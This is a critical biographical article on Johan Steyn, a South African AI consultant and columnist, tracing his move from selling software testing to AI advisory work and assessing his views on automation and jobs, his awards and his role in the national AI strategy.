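# Johan Steyn: career and public work of a South African AI commentator

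## From software testing to artificial intelligence

Johan Steyn is a South African consultant, columnist and conference speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). He works from Johannesburg, founded the advisory business and website AIforBusiness.net, and calls himself an advocate of human-centred AI, the view that AI should serve people and leave them in charge. He sold and managed software testing before moving into AI, and he writes for managers deciding whether to buy the technology and how to use it. The newspaper Business Day has published his columns, and its website, BusinessLIVE, has an author page for him, *Johan Steyn*. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, has interviewed him since at least 2017 and chose him to host its AI conference in April 2026, as Tredger reported in *AI guru Johan Steyn to MC ITWeb AI Summit 2026* (2025). He is not the finance lecturer profiled in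 Stellenbosch University's *Johan Steyn*, a former investment professional who joined the university's business management department in 2018.

### Employment before AIforBusiness.net

Many published biographies of Steyn share whole sentences, which suggests that he supplied the text himself, and few are dated. An early version is the author's note to his 2017 book, which the self-publishing platform Leanpub still sells. It describes him as a business development specialist who had spent 20 years selling technology products and services in South Africa and Europe, the last ten of them in software quality assurance and testing. That would mean he started in sales in about 1997 and moved into testing in about 2007. A later biography, on Steyn's sales page for *The Business of Software Testing*, describes him as a "technologist and management consultant" and lists two decades of work in computer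 hardware distribution, software development and mobile phone technology. Neither version names an employer or gives a year for the roughly ten years he worked before moving into testing.

Software quality assurance is the work of checking that software does what it should, including testing it before release. The South African Qualifications Authority (SAQA) describes the tester's job as a practical investigation to inform stakeholders whether a product meets the business and technical requirements behind its design and works as expected. On a bank's payment app, a tester would check that a transfer leaves one account and reaches the other exactly once, and that the app refuses a payment the customer cannot cover. Large companies often buy this work from outside firms. Steyn sold these services for "nearly a decade", by his own account, and many of his main customers were in banking and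 financial services.

Steyn names two of his employers from that period, the software quality company SQS and the global consulting firm Accenture. SQS's South African arm was starting to expand into management consulting when it issued the press release *SQS now offering business analysis courses* (ITWeb, 2017). Steyn's biographies give no years for either job and do not make clear which came first.

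By December 2017 he had moved to the customer's side, as senior manager for enterprise quality assurance at Nedbank, one of South Africa's largest banks. *Software testing professionals need business skills too* (Pazvakavambwa, 2017), which includes an interview with him in that role, provides the only firm date for the job. It is not known when he joined or left the bank.

His next known employer was IQbusiness, a South African management consultancy. Doyle (2019), in *Building an AI-powered organisation*, introduced him as a "portfolio lead" there on 1 August 2019, so he had left Nedbank at some point in the previous 20 months. He also held the title Senior Manager: Process Innovation, according to an undated speaker profile, ITWeb's *Johan Steyn*, and van de Groenendaal's *Panel discussion*, an account of a September debate that omits the year. It is unclear whether this was a promotion,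 a sideways move or another name for the same job. He was still at the firm on 22 April 2021, when he moderated a webinar for the Institute of Information Technology Professionals South Africa (IITPSA, 2021).

The dates of Steyn's job at PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, are the hardest to establish. A second ITWeb speaker profile, also titled *Johan Steyn*, lists him as Lead Architect: Automation at PwC South Africa, but it is undated, so it is good evidence only for the title. On 1 July 2021, the testing company Sogeti (2021) introduced him to its podcast audience as a lead architect in automation, without naming an employer. If that was the PwC title, he changed jobs within about ten weeks of the April webinar. The end date is even less clear. PURCOSA's *Johan Steyn*, a profile for a 2022 procurement conference, lists PwC with Nedbank and Accenture as firms for which he "has worked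 in senior roles". That reads like a list of past jobs, but the profile also says he speaks in his personal capacity, which speakers tend to say when they still have an employer.

*Johan Steyn*, the current profile from his speaking agency, HDS Entertainment, describes his career as consulting at Accenture and PwC. It omits SQS, IQbusiness and the ten or more years he spent in software testing, and it includes Nedbank only in a list of corporate clients. He may well have advised the bank later, but the profile leaves out that he once worked there.

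### *The Business of Software Testing*

Steyn's first known statement of the ideas he later applied to AI dates from that missing decade. *The Business of Software Testing*, a 36-page e-book, came out in 2017, while he was at Nedbank. It has eight chapters and a conclusion. The first two chapters, "A brave new world" and "Software testing is big business", are followed by one on planning a career and two on bringing new people into the trade, the second titled "Testing interns - thrown to the wolves". The last three cover buying testing, selling it and starting a testing company. The chapters average fewer than five pages, so they can do little more than introduce their topics.

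Steyn wrote it after moving from selling to buying. On the sales page he recalls his frustration with many of his former customers. They were test managers who had risen through the ranks and knew their craft well but understood little about business, and they let technology, test tools and frameworks drive their decisions. In the interview with Pazvakavambwa he explained that this happens because companies promote good testers into jobs that involve less and less testing. He said the new managers have to recruit, budget, forecast, deal with suppliers and cope with office politics without being taught how.

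The sales page is muddled about the purpose of testing. Steyn seems to criticise these managers for seeing testing as a means to an end, namely lower risk, faster launches and controlled costs. Yet he told Pazvakavambwa that testing is a means to an end, and that testers should start from what customers and stakeholders want. He made the same argument in *Essential business skills for software testers*, an undated Bizcommunity article from his time at IQbusiness. This view, unlike the one on the sales page, fits the rest of his argument.

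The article is also more specific than the interview about what a tester should know. It lists how the company buys things, when budgets are approved, how a request for proposals (a document inviting suppliers to bid) works, what a master agreement with a supplier contains and how that supplier measures its own performance. Steyn wanted to drop the word "tester". Under older methods, testers checked a finished product at the end of a project, and developers tended to look down on them. Agile development, which works in short cycles, and DevOps, which brings together the people who write software and the people who run it, spread the checking across the whole project. Whoever does the checking has to write code and sit with the developers, and Steyn preferred to call that person a quality engineer. To support his case for business skills, he cited an estimate, without a source, that a third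 of the world's IT budgets goes on software quality.

The book also advised testers on promoting themselves. Steyn told Pazvakavambwa that most testers have never learned to sell themselves, and he wanted them to build a brand, network with their peers and ask whether others saw them as thought leaders. One reason was that many testers dream of opening their own consultancy, but he said those who try fail within a year because they know nothing about raising money, managing cash flow or pitching to a client. He offered no figures for that failure rate.

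Steyn followed his own advice with a podcast, *The Business of Testing*, which ran to at least 34 episodes. Most were interviews with testers from several countries, and others were readings of the book's first two chapters. Its audience on the podcast app Castbox was small, at 21 subscribers and 484 plays, but those figures exclude listeners on other apps. He kept up the habit after moving on from testing, and his biographies now regularly call him a "thought leader", which he had encouraged testers to become in 2017.

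### The turn to AI

No known interview or biography gives Steyn's reason for turning to AI, but he made the change between December 2017 and August 2019. The Nedbank interview was about testers, though he mentioned "cognitive" technology and the internet of things among the influences changing their work. Twenty months later, Doyle presented him as chair of the IITPSA's special interest group on AI and robotics, his earliest firmly dated AI role. He was also due to give a conference talk on how to build an "AI-powered organisation".

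Steyn's work in software testing may have led him to artificial intelligence. *Essential Business Skills for Software Testers*, an undated abstract for an SQA Days conference talk, describes robotics and AI as already changing testing. It names no speaker but is probably his, since it has the same title as his Bizcommunity article. An automated test is a script that operates a program much as a user would, and the office automation he later promoted works in much the same way, so it was a short step for someone who had sold automated testing. This is an inference from the nature of the work, and Steyn may have had other reasons.

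Steyn continued to discuss software testing after he moved into AI. The 2021 Sogeti podcast was about AI in test engineering, and used the comparison of an old car with a new Formula 1 engine, which goes fast, breaks fast and needs a team of experts to maintain it. In *145. AI in Software Testing* (2024), an episode of his later podcast, AI for Business, he discussed using AI to test software and the newer problem of testing AI systems.

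### The business problem before the tool

Much of his early advice concerned robotic process automation (RPA), software that imitates a person's clicks and keystrokes to carry out routine office tasks. An RPA "bot" might open each incoming invoice, copy the amount and the supplier's number, and enter them in the accounting system. IT-Online reported that at an IITPSA webinar, apparently in 2020, Steyn called RPA a "doing" technology, which carries out steps that people have programmed, and AI a "learning" technology, which can find patterns nobody asked it to look for. He recommended RPA for payroll, sales orders, invoices and similar back-office work, and thought South African companies were adopting it too slowly.

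Steyn attached conditions that could have come from the testing book. In his view, a bot cannot fix a badly designed process or poor data, and companies should automate only where they have a business case, starting with small pilots in high-value processes. He also described a failure he would have known from supplying testing services, in which the vendor finishes the contract and leaves, the process changes, and nobody updates the bot's script.

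His forecasts have changed more than his advice. At the webinar he expected RPA to reach saturation within five years, with every organisation using it to some extent. By June 2022 he was telling a conference that the technology was "fundamentally limited" and would vanish, as Mungadze reported in *Industry expert predicts demise of robotic process automation* (2022). In the same speech he told companies to keep using it for what it does well, in combination with machine learning and other tools, which is hard to reconcile with its disappearance. He objected that companies counted bots and automated tasks when they should have looked at the effect on profit, much the same mistake as that of the 2017 test manager who cared more about tools than commercial results.

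Steyn told Doyle in 2019 that adopting AI is a business initiative before it is a technical one, and that a company must first understand which problem it wants to solve. He warned executives against vendors who offer AI as a quick fix, and his 20 years of selling technology gave the warning some weight. He said a company should begin where its data are mature, its documented processes already work, and its leaders understand what the change will do to their teams. *The perils and promise of smart automation in South Africa* (Steyn, 2021) describes how projects fail without this groundwork: technical staff are keen to get their hands on a new platform, nobody defines the business case properly, and the project loses its funding. Steyn advised companies to improve their existing processes and make better use of the tools they already own before buying more.

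Steyn's audience and his attention to workers both changed between the book and this later advice. In 2017 he told technicians to learn about business. By 2021 he was also complaining that many top executives knew little about smart technology and what it might do to their organisations. The testing book addresses professionals with careers to manage, while the 2021 article discusses employees who may lose their jobs in a country with high unemployment and an education system that has fallen behind. He also criticised companies for treating automation as a technical project while ignoring its effect on staff.

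The advice is sensible and hard to fault, partly because it is so general. Other consultants give it too, and Steyn supports it mainly with his own experience and round numbers. He told the 2022 conference that 80% of businesses worldwide had not had the returns they expected from automation and digitisation, but Mungadze's report names no study behind the figure. In these articles and talks, he names no client that did better by putting the problem first.

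At a later forum on process automation, which ITWeb hosted with the software vendor Kofax, Steyn said that companies were automating "the wrong things" for the wrong reasons. He urged managers to get to know the people who do the work before choosing what to automate. He said that helping those people do their jobs faster and better might not involve technology at all, and in some cases he recommended "de-automation".

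## Chairing the AI group of South Africa's IT institute

Steyn gave much of this advice as chair of the IITPSA's Special Interest Group on AI and Robotics (SIGAIR). The institute, a professional body for people who work in IT, dates from 1957 and used to be called the Computer Society South Africa. Phahlamohlaka (2025), in *MSA Annual Report 2025*, mentions numerous events each year by the institute's chapters and special interest groups. Under Steyn, SIGAIR's visible work consisted mainly of free webinars in which he spoke or interviewed guests. His successor, Antony Makins, has described the group's mandate more ambitiously, as helping organisations to combine technology, governance and professional standards.

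### Two chairs and a board candidacy

Steyn was chair of SIGAIR by 1 August 2019, when Doyle interviewed him, and still held the post on 29 June 2022, when Mungadze covered his speech on robotic process automation, so he served for at least almost three years. Makins appears as chair in EngineerIT's *AI drives changes in SA IT skills needs*, an article from the week after the January 2026 Davos meeting, and in IT-Online's interview with him about automation that March. The exact date of the handover is unclear, but it fell within the three and a half years after Steyn's speech. Online biographies are a poor guide to the date because some are out of date. The profile of Steyn on the site of SwissCognitive, an international network of business leaders and AI specialists, still gives SIGAIR chair as his main title.

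His other office was in the Gauteng Chapter, the institute's largest, which covers the province around Johannesburg and Pretoria. Its members elected him to the committee for 2021 along with Stephan Strydom, Saba Rahimi and Jeremiah Taguta, according to EngineerIT's *SA leans toward dystopian tech future unless moves are made soon*. Dickson Willie, who had chaired the chapter for two years, stepped down at the same time, and the committee was to choose a replacement later.

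Steyn chaired the chapter at some point, as an undated IT-Online article gives him both titles, but he was probably not Willie's immediate successor. When he stood for the institute's board in August 2021, the candidate biographies from IITPSA (2021) listed him as chair of SIGAIR and an elected member of the Gauteng committee, and he is unlikely to have left out the higher office if he held it. Rahimi was chapter chair by January 2026. The other board candidates were Lynn Futcher, an associate professor at Nelson Mandela University, and Josine Overdevest, a consultant in digital development. It is unclear whether Steyn won a seat.

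According to the same biography, he was at PwC by August 2021. An IITPSA announcement for 20 May still listed him at IQbusiness, so he probably changed employers between May and August.

### The webinars

In April 2020 the institute began a series of online talks called "Tabling Tech", and Steyn gave the first, which lasted 45 minutes. IITPSA's announcement, *Business Functions ready for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the date as Wednesday 29 April without a year, but 29 April was a Wednesday in 2020. Tony Parry, the institute's chief executive, told ChannelWise that the series would cover technical and business topics for both IT professionals and the managers who make the decisions.

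Steyn described uses for AI in several company departments. In recruitment, he said, it could scan candidates' social media feeds and monitor their "micro-expressions", or brief facial movements, during interviews. It could also warn companies when they were about to lose people with key skills. Research teams could use it to assess early ideas, and IT departments to predict outages. He thought contact centres and accounting departments were already using it effectively. ChannelWise records no doubts from him about the accuracy or fairness of judging applicants by their facial movements, although he did tell companies to consider the legal and regulatory implications of any AI project.

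Most of his conditions were the ones he had given Doyle the year before, such as mature processes and a defined business problem. He added advice on contracts, drawn from his years as a supplier, that customers should find out who will own the intellectual property and whether the supplier will train their staff. He also considered culture one of the biggest obstacles. Many employees do not know what AI is and fear that it will replace them, so he recommended a small pilot to prove that it "doesn't threaten jobs". A small pilot may show that five people in one team work better with a new tool, but it cannot prove that jobs are safe, because the company will decide about the other 200 employees later, when it knows how much labour the tool saves.

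The 2021 programme was broader. On 7 April Steyn interviewed Tshilidzi Marwala, of the University of Johannesburg, about his book *Closing the Gap*. According to IITPSA (2021), the book covers the effects of earlier industrial revolutions on Africa and sets out several possible futures. Two weeks later Steyn discussed automation and jobs with Zanele May, who ran the automation centre at the insurer Sanlam, and Atenkosi Ngubevana, who had set up the first robotic process automation centre at the mobile operator Vodacom. In its announcement, IITPSA took the position that South African businesses needed to automate their offices rapidly to compete for international work, and asked how leaders should weigh that against keeping and retraining their staff. Nobody on the advertised panel represented the employees whose jobs were under discussion.

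His 20 May session was about chatbots, and its two speakers both sold them: Harmony Mothibe of BotsZA and Antoine Paillusseau of Finchatbot, which supplies financial companies. In its announcement, IITPSA (2021) acknowledged that a chatbot often seems like a "glorified FAQ page". The speakers were to discuss a newer kind that learns from a customer's profile and personal data.

The two later sessions that year focused more on society than on office work. In August, Steyn talked to Jacques Ludik, an AI entrepreneur, about Ludik's book on the democratisation of AI. According to the description of the recording, IITPSA's *AI to Benefit Everyone* (2021), the government and many large businesses "are not awake" to the pace of change. Ludik returned on 28 October to discuss AI ethics with Renée Cummings, a criminal psychologist and AI ethicist who joined from New York (Sapiens, *Artificial Intelligence*).

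On 27 January 2022, SIGAIR held a joint event with the institute's group for software testing, Steyn's former field. The guest was Rik Marselis, a Dutch author on software quality who worked for Sogeti, the testing company whose podcast had featured Steyn six months earlier. IITPSA's announcement, *Quality Software in the AI era* (2022), argues that the quality engineer's job is becoming more important because a fault in a connected device that acts on its own, such as a pacemaker, can injure someone.

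### Automation and the people it replaces

Steyn made his clearest argument on automation and jobs in the IT-Online article from his time in both chairs. He began with his usual advice that a company should identify its business problem before choosing a technology. He said many organisations automate primarily to cut headcount, which he called "ethically wrong". He argued that this was also short-sighted, because a company that grows later may need the experienced people it let go. He concluded that digital transformation should always put people first, and that employers should use technology to make their existing staff more valuable.

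Starting from the business problem does not by itself protect jobs. A company may decide that its problem is the wage bill and dismiss half a department while still following Steyn's advice on the order of decisions. His case for keeping people has to rest on the moral claim and on the prediction that employers will want the experience back.

He asserted the moral claim more than he argued for it. IT-Online reports his concern for workers and their families, but no account of what an employer owes them or for how long. The claim is also narrow, because it condemns only a motive. If a bank automates its loan approvals to give customers a faster answer, and afterwards finds that it needs only half its clerks, the clerks lose their jobs but the bank has done nothing wrong by this test, because cutting staff was never its primary aim.

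Steyn's prediction that experienced staff "may be needed" is more useful to a manager than his ethical argument, because a manager can accept it without sharing his ethics. For example, an accounts clerk with 15 years' experience knows which supplier tends to bill twice for one delivery. A bot that copies invoices into the system will enter both, and the company will then regret dismissing the clerk. How often companies regret such dismissals depends on whether they grow, how long a replacement takes to learn the job and how much they save in wages in the meantime. A business in a shrinking market could weigh these factors honestly and still decide to dismiss staff. Steyn gave no example of an employer that had regretted doing so.

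His remarks elsewhere make the argument harder still to defend. At the Gauteng meeting that elected him, in a speech mostly about a possible dystopian future, he said that companies "have to automate to become globally competitive" and asked what would happen to their people. He told the EngineerIT reporter's audience that retraining was already too slow to avoid mass job losses. If he is right, an employer that keeps everyone on may lose business to a rival that does not, and its staff may lose their jobs a few years later anyway.

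The two positions are partly compatible. Competition may force a company to automate without forcing it to dismiss anyone, provided it can use the time saved to do more work. If an insurer's 100 clerks can now handle twice as many claims, it needs no redundancies if it can find twice as many customers. Otherwise, it must choose between cutting costs and keeping all its clerks. A manager would most want guidance on that choice, but Steyn gives none in his remarks.

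Steyn was gloomier still in *Mitigating the societal impact of the digital workforce*, an undated opinion piece that he signed as SIGAIR chair, though "in his personal capacity". It appeared on the website of CLEVVA, a South African company that sells "digital workers", which are programs that answer customers' queries by following a company's rules. Steyn praised CLEVVA by name in the article. He wrote that the evidence pointed to large-scale employment losses from the next generation of AI, and that better-educated people would gain most. He proposed consulting workers, addressing their fears and planning for their future skills. He was confident that a suitable change management plan "will ensure people will cooperate" and even make them more excited.

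This is the weakest part of his case. In 2020 he had treated the fear of replacement largely as a misunderstanding that a good pilot would clear up, but here he shared the fear and still recommended much the same response. Consultation may well produce a better system, since the people who do the work know where it goes wrong, but it does not give a dismissed worker an income. Steyn also addressed his advice to individual employers, while the competitive pressure he described acts on all of them together.

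Makins, who took over both the chair and the subject, agrees that companies should retrain people rather than replace them, but he puts more emphasis on the role of the state. He told IT-Online in March 2026 that "everything starts with legislation", which companies then build into their own rules. He also said that companies used to design their systems around human beings and now design them around the efficiency of the process, a trend that, if he is right, runs against a people-first approach.

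Employers lean towards Steyn's pessimism. EngineerIT cites World Economic Forum figures from January 2026 in which 53.3% of the global business community expected AI to displace a large number of existing jobs, and 23.5% expected it to create a large number of new ones. IITPSA members quoted in the same article are divided. Karabo Manyaka, a senior manager at the state IT agency SITA, thought AI was changing technical work without removing the need for skilled people, while George Palmer, an IT executive, thought it could replace traditional business analysts fairly quickly.

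### The forecast that RPA would vanish

Steyn made his most quotable prediction as chair in June 2022, about RPA. The article's headline referred to the technology's "demise", and Mungadze opened by writing that its use was coming to an end. In the passages Mungadze quotes directly, Steyn is milder, describing RPA as a limited but useful "part of a cocktail" of tools. The claim that RPA would vanish appears only in Mungadze's paraphrase. Steyn may have said it in the speech, but the quoted passages don't imply it, and Mungadze gives no date by which it was supposed to happen.

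He complained that companies had tried to digitise whole businesses with the technology and had automated "tasks not value streams". A value stream is the full sequence of work that ends in something a customer receives. A bot may enter an invoice in four seconds where a clerk took four minutes, but if the invoice then waits nine days for a manager's signature, the supplier gets paid hardly any sooner. The company can report thousands of automated tasks and see almost no difference in its results.

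His claim that 80% of businesses were disappointed is unsourced and gives the forecast little support. It covers automation and digitisation in general, so it doesn't show whether RPA had done better or worse than the rest.

Four months later Steyn was writing as though the technology had a future. In his Business Day column *Robotic process automation must be used for its intended purpose*, he blamed the consulting firms that sell RPA, which are often under pressure to sell as many licences as a customer will buy. Businesses end up with robots that they barely use or never switch on. Overselling is a different problem from a technical limit. A company with 50 licences and work for only ten bots has bought too many, but those ten may be doing their job perfectly well.

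Developments since then fit the milder version of the forecast better. Makins said in March 2026 that large South African banks and telecoms companies were using advanced automation and "integrating AI into these processes", which is close to Steyn's cocktail. He did not mention RPA by name, so his remarks don't show how many bots are still running. He told IT-Online that small and mid-sized businesses had been slow to adopt automation, and that even in more advanced companies it was often confined to separate departments. This counts against Steyn's earlier expectation, from about 2020, that RPA would reach every organisation within five years.

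AI agents, which receive a goal and work out the steps themselves, are the most plausible reason for RPA to disappear. An RPA bot follows a script and may stop when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, while an agent can often still find the total. Steyn anticipated this general direction in his 2022 speech, when he cited a prediction that automation would progress from single tasks to assisting people and then to working autonomously. But a fixed script still has advantages for a task that never changes, because it does the same thing every time and an auditor can read it. RPA could also survive as part of a larger product in which an agent decides what to do and a script carries it out. The name might then fall out of use even though the bots kept working.

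### De-automating a business

By October 2023 Steyn was questioning whether some problems needed technology. In his Business Day column *De-automating your business could be the answer to success*, he wrote that technology "is often not the answer". He described a woman at a chamber of commerce event who often worked up to 16 hours a day and hoped that AI could help. He asked whether she had the tools she needed and what she could change in her routine. He suggested that she might be accepting too many meetings, setting her priorities badly, lacking discipline or low on energy because of her diet.

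"De-automating" is an odd word for this, since the woman had no automation to remove. The advice resembles what he had been telling companies since 2019, which was to understand the work before buying anything, but here he applied it to one person's day. It is reasonable, if limited, because software that schedules meetings more efficiently will not help someone who should be declining half of them.

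But most of the causes he suggested were within her control, and a 16-hour day can have other causes. Her employer may have given her two people's work, perhaps after the kind of headcount cut that Steyn had called unethical. In that case, neither an AI assistant nor a better diet would solve the problem, and the people-first answer would be to hire someone.

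## Adviser, speaker and teacher

Steyn now gives advice of this kind for a living through AIforBusiness.net, his consultancy and website. He posts his articles, newsletter and videos there, and prospective clients can contact him through the site. The founding date is uncertain. An undated author profile on Leanpub gives the web address but introduces him as a management consultant and chair of SIGAIR, so he may have had the site before he made it a business. The earliest firm date is 26 September 2022, when BusinessLIVE published his feature on the South African company Amathuba AI, *Rocking the AI boat*, which he signed as founder of AIforBusiness.net.

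Steyn sells training, strategy advice and talks. In PROpulsion's *AI Trends and Challenges for the Future with Johan Steyn* (2024), a podcast interview for financial planners, he said he trains people at universities and companies to understand AI, and helps companies make sure their AI strategy works for them. In April 2024 he released an episode of AI for Business containing the audio of a webinar he had given with CTU Training on writing prompts, the instructions a user types into a chatbot.

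His agency, HDS Entertainment, lists 12 corporate clients: the banks Absa, Nedbank, Investec and FNB, the insurers Discovery and Liberty, the retailer Woolworths, and Samsung, Unilever, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The list has no dates or descriptions of the work. Some of these companies may have booked him only for an hour's talk, so the list is better evidence that they hired him than that he guided any AI project.

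### Speaking

HDS Entertainment offers Steyn as a speaker on a dozen keynote topics, from AI in financial services to the future of education, but some of his most prominent bookings have been as a host. In November 2025, Tredger announced that Steyn would be master of ceremonies at the ITWeb AI Summit, scheduled for 22 April 2026 at The Forum in Bryanston, Johannesburg. The announcement doesn't mention a talk by him. The organisers planned sessions on cyber security, AI governance and funding AI infrastructure. They also wanted to discuss whether South Africa should develop its own AI capabilities and data infrastructure, and how AI that runs on local devices could serve poorer communities. Ntando Sibanda, the conference producer, wanted delegates to hear from local businesses about their difficulties in adopting AI.

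His contributor page on ITWeb lists much the same role at a dinner for chief information officers and other executives, where he was to welcome the guests, introduce the topic and lead a discussion. He also speaks at events for particular industries. Future Hospitality, a conference for the hotel trade, scheduled him for an hour-long session on AI in hospitality on Thursday 19 June, probably in 2025, when that date fell on a Thursday.

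### Advice on AI projects

Steyn told PROpulsion's listeners, "tongue in cheek", that a company that does not yet use Excel properly should not even look at AI. He added that some business problems, such as toxic leadership or employees who do not understand their jobs, have no technological answer. In *A Common Sense Approach For AI*, an episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ?, he similarly discussed starting with people, getting genuine support from the business side and checking that AI is the best solution.

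All this is close to what he told Doyle in 2019, but his advice on who should build the system is newer. He wants the core team to include people from human resources, legal, procurement, finance and change management, as well as the vendor and the technology department. He also wants its members to come from different cultures.

He explained why with the example of a bank that wants to find the families among its 600,000 customers to sell them education products. If he designed the algorithm, he said, he would start from his own picture of a family, a man and a woman who may have children. A colleague would need to ask about same-sex couples, single parents and people without children, and he guessed that there were 12 or 13 variations. The narrow definition would be unfair, and it would also hurt sales, because a single mother saving for school fees is the kind of customer the bank wants.

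Steyn also recommended testing a chatbot on a small group of its intended users before releasing it, because its language may be too difficult for them or may offend them. He pointed out that people in many South African cultures follow more protocol when they speak to their elders, which a chatbot built on English data may not do.

This is more specific than most of his earlier advice, and a manager could act on it the same week. Steyn acknowledged a drawback when he warned against over-engineering and said that companies need to release products quickly. A bank can spare someone from each of six departments, but a financial planner with three employees has no procurement department. For a firm that small, the trial with real customers is probably the more useful half of the advice. A mixed team will catch the mistake about families only if its members feel free to contradict whoever is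 in charge.

### The Africa Tech Authors & Speakers Forum

Steyn also founded the Africa Tech Authors & Speakers Forum to encourage African technology professionals to write articles and speak in public, especially those whose voices are "often overlooked", according to his organiser page on the ticketing site Quicket. In the notes to a February 2025 episode of AI for Business, he justified the forum by arguing that most of the voices driving technological change come from the "Global North" and that Africans should tell their own story.

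His guest in that episode was Nomsa Nteleko of Amathuba AI, the subject of his 2022 feature, in which he wrote that he was proud to be associated with her and her team. She talked about speaking in a male-dominated field and getting over self-doubt. Ten days later Steyn's podcast featured Orediretse Molebaloa, who heads solution engineering in Africa for the communications company Infobip. The episode notes include advice for would-be speakers to study what a conference's audience wants and to bring practical experience as well as theory, along with a link to a form for joining the forum.

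Other guests were professional performers. The actor Jack Devnarain discussed confidence and storytelling. The episode notes include advice for speakers to admit when they don't know something and to learn their rights over recordings of their talks. Hykie Berg, an author and speaker, recommended speaking from the heart rather than relying heavily on notes.

These interviews are the forum's main visible product. They are free, and the advice is sound, though familiar from other guides to public speaking. But the forum was meant to get overlooked people published and onto conference programmes, and there is no public count of its members or of the articles and talks that came out of it. The idea goes back to Steyn's 2017 book, in which he urged software testers to build a personal brand.

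### Academic posts

Steyn's best-confirmed academic role is at the University of Cape Town (UCT). UCT Graduate School of Business' *Mr Johan Steyn*, a page on the school's own site, lists him as a course convenor (the person who organises and runs a course) but does not name the course. HDS Entertainment places the role in executive education, which offers short courses for working managers. The UCT page is good evidence of his job at the school but weak evidence of his other credentials, because the rest of it repeats his standard biography.

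His research fellowship at Stellenbosch University's School of Data Science and Computational Thinking has probably ended. He listed it as current in September 2022, as did IT-Online a month later. Later profiles conflict. SwissCognitive, his BusinessLIVE author page and a second booking agency, Elegant Entertainment, describe him as a fellow. ITWeb's contributor page lists the fellowship as previous, HDS Entertainment calls him a former fellow, and UCT and Future Hospitality use the past tense.

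The second group is more reliable. SwissCognitive and Elegant Entertainment still call him chair of SIGAIR, a post that Makins held by January 2026, so neither description is up to date. A biography is also more likely to keep a lapsed title by accident than to list a current one as finished. None of these descriptions comes from Stellenbosch, and what he researched there is unknown.

Steyn is also an adjunct professor at the School of Business of Woxsen University in India. Adjuncts normally teach part-time and are not permanent staff. He has held the post since at least September 2022, when he described himself as "on the faculty", and every profile that mentions it lists it as current. However, the profiles agree partly because they share the same text, and Woxsen published none of them.

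The Woxsen post probably explains why people differ over his title. BusinessLIVE billed him as "Prof Johan Steyn" in 2022, and Milpark Business School did the same in *MBS presents the Q&A on AI with Prof. Johan Steyn* (2023). UCT calls him "Mr". Both can be correct, since UCT did not appoint him as a professor and need not use another university's title. But Steyn's known career was in sales, software testing and consulting, so "Prof" in a newspaper may lead readers to assume wrongly that he is a career academic.

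### Awards and rankings

Steyn has served as a Global AI Ambassador for SwissCognitive. ITWeb's contributor page describes the role as past, while Elegant Entertainment describes it as current. BusinessLIVE and Milpark Business School also report that SwissCognitive recognised him as one of the top 50 global voices on AI. SwissCognitive's own profile of him includes him in its circle of experts but mentions neither the ambassadorship nor the ranking. It is unclear how SwissCognitive chose the 50, and UCT and HDS Entertainment omit the ranking. Elegant Entertainment also says he has collaborated with the United Nations, Oxford and Cambridge, but gives no details of any project.

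The award that appears most often in his biographies is "Best AI & Robotics Management Consultant" for 2019, from the British magazine Wealth & Finance. An ITWeb profile from his time at IQbusiness already includes it. The magazine belongs to AI Global Media, a Staffordshire publisher that runs awards under many titles and sells publicity to the winners. (The "AI" in its name has nothing to do with artificial intelligence.)

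Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, examined how the company ran one of these schemes in 2018, after someone at a garden design firm complained about emails from its trade magazine Build. In the first email, Build told the firm it had "received a nomination". Build's own researchers had nominated 644 companies that year, while outside votes and self-nominations totalled 19. Build set the categories after the entries arrived, so each category had a single nominee, and 156 companies won. Winners could then buy promotional packages for between £425 and £3,295.

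Build replied that winning and a basic listing were free, and that buying publicity did not affect the result. The ASA nevertheless ruled that the emails were misleading because they implied a vote and a robust contest. CEO Monthly, another of the publisher's magazines, describes a similar arrangement, with no compulsory costs for winners and benefits they can choose to buy.

The ruling did not concern Wealth & Finance, and the publisher may have changed its methods before Steyn's award. There is no evidence that he paid for anything. But his category is as narrow as the ones Build tailored to its entrants, and it is not known whether he had any competitors. The award is therefore weak evidence that he was better than other consultants, although his biographies often put it first.

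The evidence that he was a finalist for the 2022 IT Personality of the Year award is much stronger. The prize is one of the IITPSA's annual President's Awards, which date from 1979. According to an undated ITWeb description, anyone can nominate a candidate by submitting details of their work, and the organisers check that each entry is suitable. The judges include the IITPSA's president, chief executive and a vice-president, two senior editors from ITWeb and Brainstorm magazine, and representatives of the research firm Gartner and the Gordon Institute of Business Science. Previous winners join them where possible.

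*IITPSA announces finalists for President's Awards 2022* (Malinga, 2022) lists Steyn as a finalist alongside four chief executives: Queen Ndlovu of QP Drone Tech, Lillian Barnard of Microsoft South Africa, Carey van Vlaanderen of the security company ESET's South African business, and Nyari Samushonga of WeThinkCode. Samushonga won (Hypertext, 2022). Malinga wrote that the prize recognises a positive impact on the industry over the past year, while IT-Online's criteria also allow for contributions over several years.

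He faced real competition from prominent people, and independent reporters recorded it. However, he already had ties to the judges. He had chaired one of the IITPSA's groups until at least that June, and ITWeb had been interviewing him for years. Such ties are common in a small industry and do not mean that anyone favoured him.

### The national AI strategy

The most consequential claim about Steyn is that he helped shape South Africa's AI strategy, though sources differ on how large a role they give him. HDS Entertainment credits him with contributing to "work developing recommendations" towards a strategy, while SwissCognitive writes that he "advises on" it. PROpulsion introduced him as a "key figure" in the strategy's development and said he had sat on working groups linked to the National Advisory Council on Innovation (NACI), which advises the government on science and innovation policy,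 and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research organisation.

The project did exist. *South Africa*, a case study of the country's AI policy by Chiwewe and Marivate (2025), reported that NACI had begun an initiative, led by the CSIR, to develop recommendations for a national strategy, but did not name the participants. Its description closely matches HDS Entertainment's wording, and the timing fits, since Steyn's interviewer introduced him in August 2024 as "now part of the working group".

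Steyn did not correct him, but said that "quite a lot of people" were involved. He was glad that they included practitioners as well as academics and officials, and he hoped the work would move quickly and not become too academic. He did not describe anything he had written, proposed or changed, and it is unclear when he joined. The evidence supports the mildest of the three versions, that he was one of many contributors to a set of recommendations, and falls well short of showing that he was a "key figure".

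*South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits* (Mzekandaba, 2024) quotes Steyn as an outside commentator on a separate document, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' draft AI plan. He called the plan impressive, if rather academic, and remarked that academics had written it. He wanted teachers and community leaders involved, because a plan made without them could easily fail in rural areas. His main worry was that schools were not producing enough people ready for work or further study, and he expected the plan to "fall flat" unless it dealt with that. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer, was much harsher and thought the department should rework the whole document before asking anyone to comment on it.

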